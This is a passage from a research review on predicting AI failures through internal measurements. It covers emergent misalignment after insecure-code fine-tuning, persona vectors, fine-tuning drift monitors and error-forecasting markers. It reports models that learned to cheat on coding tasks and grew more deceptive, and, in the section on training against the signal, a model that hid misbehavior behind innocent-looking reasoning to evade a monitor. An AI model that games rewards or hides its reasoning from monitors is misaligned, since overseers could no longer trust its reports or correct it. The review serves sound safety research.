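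When two solutions fit the data equally well, the theory predicts a preference for the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore added strings that were properly nested except for a surplus pair of closing brackets at the end, which should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. All 100 new models learned the counting rule, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. To get the opposite effect, they added strings with nearly equal counts, which should have raised the LLC of the counting rule. Average accuracy rose to 49.7%, but not for the reason they had predicted. The LLC of both rules fell, and that of the nesting rule fell further. They suggest that the equation may hold only when the changes to the data are very small.

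The result is impressive because each added string gets the same label under both rules. It suggests that a developer could influence how a model behaves on unseen inputs without having examples of those inputs. But Wang and Murfet chose the strings by measuring 30 trained models that covered both solutions, so they already had models that had learned the unwanted one. Anyone who understood the two rules this well could also have added "))((" to the training data with the right label. The method would be most valuable when nobody can write such an example, but in that case the developer may also lack a model of the bad solution to measure.

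### Whether the important changes are sudden

Some researchers argue that sudden changes matter most for safety. Developers can foresee a gradual change by extrapolating from earlier checkpoints, which gives them time to respond, but this fails when the change is sudden. Olsson and colleagues raise this concern about harmful behavior, and mention that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the measure that training rewards, can appear abruptly. On this view, developers with limited time should focus on the points in training where internal measurements change suddenly.

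Critics object that nobody has shown that large language models go through true phase transitions during training. In singular learning theory, a phase transition occurs when a different solution becomes the most probable one as the amount of data grows. An S-shaped curve, flat, then steep, then flat again, isn't enough to show this, because much simpler processes produce the same shape.

For example, suppose a circuit has two parts with strengths a and b, and works only to the extent of their product. If the loss is ½(1 − ab)², gradient descent strengthens each part in proportion to the other:

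da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

If both parts start at 0.01, their product reaches 1% of its final value at time 2.3, 10% at time 3.5 and 90% at time 5.7. By time 2.3 the loss has fallen by only about 2%, but it then drops steeply. The product grows by nearly the same factor in each unit of time from the start until the circuit is partly working, so someone who measured it could have predicted the drop. An induction circuit also has two parts that achieve little without each other, so its sudden arrival may be partly of this kind. If so, someone who knew which two parts to measure would have a better chance of forecasting it.

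The choice of score can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and errors are independent, a steady rise in accuracy per token from 50% to 90% lifts the share of correct answers from 0.1% to 35%. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a long-running dispute over whether this effect explains why abilities such as multi-step arithmetic appear abruptly in larger models. Some studies in the review still found sharp jumps when they used continuous scores. The induction bump can't be an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, because it appears in the loss itself.

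The checkpoint studies suggest that internal structure forms both gradually and abruptly. Ge and colleagues found features of both kinds, although a crosscoder can exaggerate the abrupt ones. Earlier work had found rapid transitions in very small networks, but Hoogland and colleagues expect that changes in larger models may be more gradual. This makes sense if a large model learns many skills at different times, since each skill would then have little effect on any overall measure.

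Gradual changes can still surprise developers. The transformer that learned linear rules became fragile over 280,000 steps, slowly enough to extrapolate the trend. But tests on typical inputs alone would not have revealed the trend, because scores on those inputs were improving. A monitor that detects only sudden changes could also miss this kind of failure.

### Two training runs from 2026

Public checkpoints let outsiders study these questions in models that people use. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5 of Apertus, a family of open models from a group of Swiss institutions. This version has models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team released major checkpoints from pretraining and separate copies of each model saved after the main stages of post-training. For the smaller model, these stages include supervised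 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training and a final round based on a published charter of values. If the finished model flatters its users, for example, an outsider can test each copy to see where the flattery began, much as Laubrock traced misjudgments about AI-written text to supervised fine-tuning. The training data are also public, so the outsider could then look for examples that might have caused it.

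Such a search can find the stage, but it may not show whether the behavior arose suddenly. If one checkpoint lacks the behavior and the next has it, the behavior could have formed in ten steps or over the whole stage. Checkpoints can also miss structure that forms early in training. Ge and colleagues couldn't study how features form in two other open families, OLMo and BLOOM, because the public checkpoints started too late. Apertus 1.5 began from the already trained models of version 1.0, so its own checkpoints don't cover early training either.

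Guide Labs, a startup, built internal measurements into its model Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. A module just before the model's output splits each prediction into contributions from known concepts and a remainder. Training rewards the model for recognizing the concepts as well as for predicting text. The built-in measurements include how accurately the model recognizes concepts and how much of its prediction passes through them.

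Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with different amounts of computation, and all of these internal measures improved with more computation. Trends fitted to the small models predicted the 8-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.11 nats and closely predicted three of its four interpretability measures. The finished model scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the design doesn't seem to hurt performance much.

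This is the closest thing here to a forecast for a full-sized language model, but it concerns averages over thousands of concepts, which can improve smoothly while a few concepts change abruptly or go wrong. A fairly important ability could also form within an error of 0.11 nats, as induction heads added only about 0.25 nats of in-context learning in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. The two numbers measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. A harmful behavior that matched none of the labeled concepts might show up only in the unlabeled remainder.

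## Internal shifts that accompany misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is better than pretraining for testing whether internal measurements can predict failures. The runs are short, so researchers can repeat them dozens of times, on both harmless and harmful data, and count the false alarms. Fine-tuning can also cause a failure that is hard to foresee from the training data, which makes it worth predicting.

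### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the request hadn't asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans when asked unrelated questions. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

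*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as serving a harmless educational purpose. The code in the second control was still insecure, so the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. What the answers imply about the answerer's character also seems to matter.

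The effect is real, but how often it appears depends on the questions, the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team chose its eight main questions after seeing the answers. About 20% of the answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, only two became misaligned with both random seeds they tried, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 models misaligned.

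### Why bad code might bring out a villain

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on what models learn in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speakers, including villains and cynics, and a model has to represent them to predict what they say next. Fine-tuning on bad answers can lower the loss by strengthening the representation of a character who would give such answers. That character also does many other bad things, so the model's behavior changes well beyond the training task.

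The OpenAI team found some support for this in reinforcement learning. When they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples. This is easier to explain if the model already had a representation of the bad character and training only had to strengthen it. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

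The necessary representations form early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that track character traits in 17 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions could still steer the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the final pretraining versions was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical and two random directions would score around 0.02. Humor, however, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

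Another explanation is that fine-tuning mainly erodes the model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein lean toward this view because the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion of safety training can't fully explain that result. The two explanations are compatible, since fine-tuning could both strengthen bad personas and weaken the assistant's usual one.

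### How OpenAI found the toxic persona feature

Model diffing compares a model's internal features before and after a stretch of training. Wang and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave a dictionary of 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.
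3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The feature with the most control over misalignment, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, had only the tenth-largest increase. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

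The toxic persona feature doesn't account for everything the misaligned models did. Steering GPT-4o with it led the model to recommend more crimes but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase them. Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice also activated different mixtures of these features.

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the team had selected the feature using models it already knew to be misaligned, including some of the models in this comparison. Two other results are better evidence that the feature can reveal something that tests miss. In one, the team varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. The model's answers became misaligned when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature was already more active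 at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. In the other, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored zero on the main test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive.

The 5% result comes from comparing separate models trained on different mixtures. It shows that a developer could have used the feature as a warning against adding more of the same data, but not that the 5% model itself would have gone on to misbehave.

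Nobody would have the 44 prompts for an unknown failure either, so the team repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor would have had to recognize them by reading the texts that activate them, because the steering test needs prompts that bring out the failure.

Repairing the model took little training. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so training on unrelated good data may suppress the spread of the bad behavior without removing its source.

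### The same features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared a version of each model fine-tuned on harmful advice with a version fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes caused by any training on medicine or law would cancel out. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were more active in the harmful version, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity were less active, as one would expect if both explanations of emergent misalignment are partly right.

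The team read the labels of the features that had shifted most and picked 126 candidates. Steering with 25 of them caused misalignment. The strongest, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Random features from the same lists of large shifts had almost no effect. How far a feature had shifted didn't predict how well it steered, so the size of a shift can narrow down the candidates but can't identify the features that matter. Choosing by label will miss any of those features whose labels sound innocent.

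*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the attention heads of different misaligned fine-tunes and found that three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every fine-tune. This is encouraging for monitoring because a detector built from one harmful dataset is more likely to work on another if both datasets change the same parts of the model.

Vetter and colleagues also asked where the persona features come from. They ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and cynical opinion posts. But fine-tuning on 1,000 such documents, reformatted as answers to prompts, made at most 4.6% of the models' own answers misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent.

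Misalignment rose to about 10% in Gemma 3, with few incoherent answers, when the model was fine-tuned on questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same documents. Similar pairs based on random documents produced only 4%, so the content matters as well as the form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role rather than teach a new one, but they can't yet say whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style causes the increase. In either case, a developer who screened training data for villainous themes would flag many web pages that do little harm.

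The team couldn't test whether these documents had created the features. The models' real pretraining data are secret, so the team used a public collection as a stand-in, and it couldn't afford to retrain a model without the documents.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that tracks a character trait. Unlike model diffing, which requires a model that has already gone wrong, extracting a persona vector requires only a description of the trait, so a developer can do it before any fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) demonstrates the method on two open models, mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

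To extract the vector for evil, an automated pipeline writes instructions that encourage evil behavior and others that discourage it. The model then answers the same questions under both. A typical setup, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues also use, has 20 questions and five versions of each instruction, giving 100 answers for each kind of instruction. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100 and discards those that don't show the intended behavior. The persona vector, v, is the mean activation for the remaining evil answers minus the mean for the remaining non-evil ones, where each answer's activation is averaged over its words at one layer. Adding v to the model's activations makes it talk about unethical acts, so v affects behavior as well as correlating with it.

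To measure how fine-tuning has moved a model along the vector, one compares its average activations on the same prompts before and after:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v / ‖v‖

Across models fine-tuned on different datasets, this shift correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows. The correlation holds even when the data was meant to teach something else. For example, training on wrong answers to math problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to invent facts. But the shift can be measured only after training, so it can be used to detect the trait but not to forecast it.

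The forecast comes from scoring the training data. For a prompt x with a training answer y, let y′ be the answer that the model would have given before training. The score, which Anthropic calls the projection difference, is

score = (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖

where h is the average activation over an answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a villain's monologue, and both the training answer and the model's own answer measure 5 along the evil vector. The score is zero, because the example gives the model no push toward evil. If a training answer measures 4 along the sycophancy vector where the model's own would measure 1, the score is 3. Averaging over all the examples gives a score for the dataset.

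These averages predicted well which datasets would induce which traits. Anthropic also tested the method on a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and models trained on the lowest-scoring conversations usually showed less. The pattern held even after another language model had filtered out examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the flagged examples would not have worried most readers, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which tended to increase sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which tended to increase fabrication.

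This is a real forecast, because the score is available before training. However, it covers only the traits that someone thought to name, and the published tests used two fairly small models. A score may also not carry over between models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that which examples cause the most depends on the model.

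### Adding the trait to keep it out

Subtracting a persona vector after training reduces the unwanted trait but also makes the model less capable. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterward, an approach Anthropic compares to a vaccine.

Suppose the harmful training answers are most probable when the model's activation along the evil vector is 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activation reaches about 5. If the developer adds 4 to the activation during training, it is already at 5, so training changes the weights little in that direction. When the developer stops adding the 4, the activation falls back to about 1.

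In Anthropic's experiments, this largely prevented the unwanted traits with little or no loss on a standard test of general knowledge. The method requires knowing in advance which trait the data will encourage, which the data scores are meant to predict.

### Monitoring seven traits at once

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to run during fine-tuning. It uses seven activation directions, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, they wrote five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, combined each prompt with 30 questions, and took the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts. They computed the directions once per model, before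 fine-tuning.

Every ten training steps, the monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each of seven directions. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then used these seven measurements to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when the estimate was above 6%.

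The team calibrated the monitor on four datasets, one of them harmless math problems, and tested it on three others. The test covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with three random seeds per dataset, for a total of 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured rate of misaligned answers was above 6%. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and raised five false alarms on the other 251 (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989.

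| What the detector used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear formula | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Directions for seven other concepts, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits matters. The choice of formula also matters, since another method based on decision trees missed about as few dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 11.6% of the safe ones.

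The seven directions work as a set of coordinates rather than as separate tests of the traits they are named after. A single axis, which combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. Three of the directions (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) were enough to reproduce the full monitor's decisions, and the traits that contributed most varied from model to model.

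Almost half of the test checkpoints were dangerous. If only one in a hundred were, the same error rates would produce about two false alarms for every correct one. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because all five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the 6% line, not from the runs that stayed safe.

### Harmless training moves the activations too

For a stricter test, the team took a fourth unseen dataset, of dangerous advice about extreme sports, and had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each of the same prompts. They fine-tuned each model separately on the two versions. The models gave misaligned answers between 7.4% and 26.4% of the time after training on the dangerous version, compared with at most 0.46% after training on the harmless one.

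The harmless version moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous version in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. An alarm based only on the size of the movement could therefore go off during ordinary training. The full monitor also uses the pattern across the seven directions, and it did much better, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

The monitor performed worse under other changes. The main experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The monitor missed more than 21% of dangerous checkpoints when the team updated all the weights instead. It missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it had not been calibrated for, though recalibration cut the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration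 didn't fix this. That is a problem for developers who download a model of unknown history.

### Whether the signal comes early

In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the monitor's first alarm came before the share of misaligned answers crossed the 6% threshold. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterward in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a way to decide, using few resources, when to run resource-intensive behavioral tests, not as an advance warning.

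This result partly follows from the design. The team fitted the monitor to each checkpoint's current rate of misaligned answers, so at best it could match that rate. Fitting it to the rate 50 steps later would have tested whether the activations contain a sign of misalignment before it appears in the answers, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also interprets those results as internal drift that becomes detectable at about the point where behavior changes. Kaplan's own experiments compare internal drift and behavior by dose instead of time, using medical training sets of 6,000 examples in which the share of harmful answers ranged from none to all. Kaplan measured internal drift with Nghiem's code and tested behavior with questions about whether a model turns down chances to expand its own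 resources. Kaplan tested the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, both with and without written reasoning before its answers.

| Harmful share of the data | Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15 points | 1 point |
| 75% | 71% | 30 points | 1 point |
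| 90% | 94% | 36 points | 9 points |
| 100% | 100% | 43 points | 12 points |

With reasoning off, the reading and the behavior moved roughly together. At a harmful share of 50%, the reading had made 49% of its full shift and the behavior 35%. This small lead could be noise, since the reading differed by 16% between two runs with different random seeds. There was little sign of the extreme sensitivity that OpenAI found at 5%; the power-seeking and honesty readings hadn't moved at 7.5%. The models and methods differ, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it suggests that not every internal measure is so sensitive.

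With reasoning on, the internal reading showed the change well before the model's answers did. At 75%, most of the internal shift had already happened, but a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, and the answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. The internal reading revealed a problem that the default test had missed and that would have surfaced if an operator had switched reasoning off to save money. A tester without access to the activations could also have found it by switching reasoning off.

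Kaplan also found that training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading without making the model's behavior less aligned. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by adding harmful content. The table measures shifts from a model trained on correct advice, and they would have been hard to interpret without that baseline. Developers who suspect a problem with their data won't always have a clean version for comparison.

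### Stopping early on behavior alone

If the activations give little advance warning, a developer may do as well by testing the model's behavior often. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout 40-step runs on insecure code and tested each by having the model complete 240 unfinished sentences. For every run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than an otherwise identical model trained on secure code. By that checkpoint, the model had learned on average 93% of what it would learn about the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8.

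These checkpoints may be less safe than they look. "Not significantly worse" does not rule out a small change, and the same 240 sentences were used both to choose the checkpoints and to judge them safe. The method also worked poorly when the training task was closer to the unwanted behavior. When the task was giving reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the learning, and no checkpoint achieved 90% of the learning while still behaving safely.

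Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give a reason to expect this. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one field and measured the same behavior in others. If p_in is the rate of bad answers in the training field and p_out the rate in another field, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.7, a model that gives unsafe medical answers half the time would give unsafe answers about home repairs 31% of the time. Stopping training when 16% of medical answers are unsafe lowers the rate for home repairs to about 12%, but only because the model has learned less overall.

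Training length, learning rate and other common settings mostly moved models along the same trade-off between performance on the training task and the spread of unsafe advice. Early stopping can therefore reduce that spread, but mainly by sacrificing task performance. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's medical results but does not explain why insecure code was different. Writing flawed code may have less in common with the behaviors they tested, so a model can master it before those behaviors change much.

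Fine-tuning only the last three layers did change the line's slope, β. After medical training, β for home-repair questions was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the team fine-tuned only the first three layers, so the harm spread less for the same amount of learning. The method didn't work for sycophancy, however. The persona account doesn't yet explain the lower slope, because steering brings out unsafe behavior most strongly in the middle layers.

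The line also provides a baseline for internal monitors. When fitted to four of the models, it predicted the fifth model's rates fairly well for unsafe advice (a median R² of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) and very well for sycophancy (0.94). This method requires only a line fitted to earlier models and the new model's rate of bad answers in the training field, with no access to activations. Nghiem and colleagues didn't include it among their baselines, so nobody knows how much their seven directions would improve on its predictions.

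### Training against the signal

If a developer trains a model to keep a reliable internal signal of misalignment low, the training might remove the bad tendency, or it might change how the network represents the tendency so that the original direction no longer tracks it. The signal falls in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the signal alone which has happened.

The clearest evidence concerns written reasoning rather than activations. Kaplan recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized a model during training whenever another model detected signs of misbehavior in its reasoning. The penalized model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Activations might be harder or easier to distort in this way. The fine-tuning studies above don't settle the question, because they used their signals to observe training, not as training targets.

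Preventative steering is a milder case because it adds a vector during training without rewarding a low reading on it. A low reading on that vector afterward is still weaker evidence than it would be if training had not used the vector. Behavioral tests, or an internal measurement not used in training, would be a better check.

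## Predicting errors on inputs a model has not yet met

Most errors that a trained model makes are ordinary, such as mistaking a truck for a car or getting a birth year wrong. These errors are useful for testing forecasts because they are common and easy to score. The studies in this section mostly try to predict where a finished model will go wrong, whereas the drift monitors in the previous section track a model while fine-tuning changes it.

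### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans, a horse famous around 1900, seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. Researchers use his name for models that reach right answers through irrelevant cues. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) traces an image classifier's decisions to individual pixels and shows that it recognized some horses by a copyright watermark. About 20% of the horse pictures in the dataset had one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the same classifier recognized boats by water and trains by rails. For years, nobody who organized or entered the competition based on this dataset noticed the watermark.

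This was underspecification, since the test pictures had watermarks too. Someone who had seen the pixel analysis could have predicted that the classifier would do worse on horse pictures without a watermark.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found the same problem in models trained without task labels. These models matter more than a single classifier because developers build many other systems on their representations. The team trained a small classifier to detect COVID-19 from the representations of one such model, PubMedCLIP, which had learned from a large collection of X-ray scans. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. But the scans came from two sources, and although the classifier made no mistakes on one, it wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19 from the other. Having measured this error, the team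 explained it by breaking down PubMedCLIP's similarity score for pairs of scans into contributions from pairs of image regions. Two COVID-19 scans got a high similarity score largely because both had text printed on them.

Another of their examples is closer to a forecast. A simple detector of manufacturing defects compares each photo of a product with photos of good ones. The analysis showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background, which suggested that it would fail without that detail. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a resizing method that smooths out fine detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images were better. However, the detector only measures distances between pixels, so it is much easier to understand than a deep network.

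### What a forecast covers

A forecast can be about a whole model (this network will do badly on new kinds of images), a class of inputs (this model will struggle with national capitals in Japanese), or one input (this answer is wrong). A developer can use the first kind to choose between models, and a tester can use the second to decide what to test. Stopping a particular mistake requires a forecast about that specific input.

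A measurement that predicts a model's overall accuracy may not predict which inputs the model will get wrong. Suppose a measurement correctly predicts that model A will classify 70% of new images correctly and model B 75%. It doesn't identify the 25% that B will get wrong, and A may classify some of those correctly even though it is less accurate overall.

### The geometry of familiar classes

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for "markers," numbers computed from a network's activations on familiar data that predict how well the network as a whole will handle unfamiliar data. They take this approach from medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone understood the mechanism.

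Their markers describe object manifolds. An object manifold is the cloud of points that a network's activations form for all images of one class, such as cats. The team measured these clouds at the last layer before the final classification.

A cloud can spread out in many directions or in only a few. A standard way to count them, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ along the cloud's main axes:

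(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Equal variances along four axes give 4. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06, because that cloud is nearly a line.

The two main markers come from a theory about how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Imagine projecting them onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension, N, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a separating boundary still exists at least half the time. For P classes,

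N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

D, the effective dimensionality, counts directions of variation, as the participation ratio does, but gives more weight to the points that matter for the boundary. R is the cloud's spread relative to its center. Ψ is the utility, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a network squeezes its clouds without making them easier to separate.

With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11.1. Reducing D to 8 lowers N to about 8.9, so compressing the clouds makes familiar classes easier to tell apart. But Chou and colleagues found that compression was a bad sign for new classes.

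Researchers trained networks from five families on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, varying the size, optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. All the networks scored above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on test images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activations to recognize the 100 different classes in CIFAR-100. Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on CIFAR-100, and their CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted these differences weakly and inconsistently. Lower effective dimensionality and lower utility predicted worse results in every family, and the participation ratio was also a good predictor.

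Chou and colleagues suggest that a heavily compressed network has overspecialized. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them needs few features, but those features are of little use for recognizing other animals. This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it by changing a network's geometry to see whether its performance on new classes improved.

### Choosing between two versions of a network

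They then tested the markers on networks that other people had trained. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two trained versions of each of 20 architectures. The newer version is always more accurate on ImageNet, the large image collection used to train them. The team predicted that whichever version had both higher dimensionality and higher utility would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction if the differences were within measurement error.

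Predictions for 14 architectures were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37% of comparisons across all 20 architectures. For one RegNet model, the newer version gained 2.7 points on ImageNet but fell from 41.8% to 28.0% on aircraft.

The gap between 73% and 37% makes the markers look better than they are. Choosing by accuracy did worse than chance because the older versions usually won. In the team's results, always picking the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers were right seven more times, all on one architecture, Wide ResNet, where they correctly favored the newer version. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to the RegNet family, so the 126 comparisons are far from independent. Still, the markers give developers a reason to choose the less accurate version,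 which few would do otherwise.

The choice of marker mattered less than one might expect, since other geometric measures and combinations scored between 62% and 76%. The type of network and the type of change mattered more:

- On the two largest vision transformers, only 5 of 18 predictions were right.
- When the classes stayed the same but the images were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.
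- Untrained networks have very high dimensionality and perform badly, so the rule applies only to trained networks with similar accuracy.
- When the team fine-tuned whole networks instead of only training a probe, the two versions ended up performing about equally well.

The markers also rank networks the same way for every dataset. They ranked the older version higher for 13 architectures, but for 10 of those the newer version was better at recognizing breeds of cats and dogs. ImageNet contains many breeds, which may be why specializing in it helped. A developer who used the markers to choose a network for sorting pets would usually have picked the worse version, even though the markers were right on average. Nor can the markers be used to predict which pets a network would get wrong.

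### Angles between concepts

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) predicts which concepts a language model will fail to combine, without running the model on those combinations.

A model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but still get the combined question wrong: "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" Lu and colleagues run the model on the two simple questions separately and record the activation at the last token of each. If the two activations point in similar directions, the team expects the representations to interfere with each other when the model needs both, as superposition predicts. In theory, a perfect decoder could still separate the overlapping features, but the team argues that real models decode imperfectly.

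Their score, compositional interference, is

CI = max over i of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j other than i

where the a's are the n directions involved. With two directions, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Perpendicular directions score 0, and directions 60 degrees apart score 0.25.

The team first tested the idea on small transformers that learned to follow made-up commands such as "jump twice." Ranking unseen commands by interference found failures better than a random order did in every model except those that got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Because the team knew all the training data, it could also check two simpler explanations: how often each word appeared in training and how often the words appeared together. Interference correlated more strongly with errors than these frequencies did in 11 of 13 settings.

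They also trained 75 models on identical data with different random seeds. A model's own ranking of the commands by difficulty predicted its errors better than about 55% of the rankings borrowed from other models. That figure would be about 50% if the data alone determined which commands were hard, so the geometry contains a little information specific to each model.

### What the correlation of −0.855 means

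Lu and colleagues sorted two-step questions for the language model Llama-3.2-3B by interference, divided them into groups and compared the groups' average accuracy. Across these groups, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions. For single questions the correlation was −0.210, so interference accounted for only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer was right.

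The team also measured how well the ranking identifies failures, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged questions that the model gets wrong, averaged over different cutoffs. A random order scores the same as the overall failure rate, which was high even though the team had kept only questions where the model could answer both parts.

| Model | Overall failure rate | Score of the interference ranking | Correlation for single questions |
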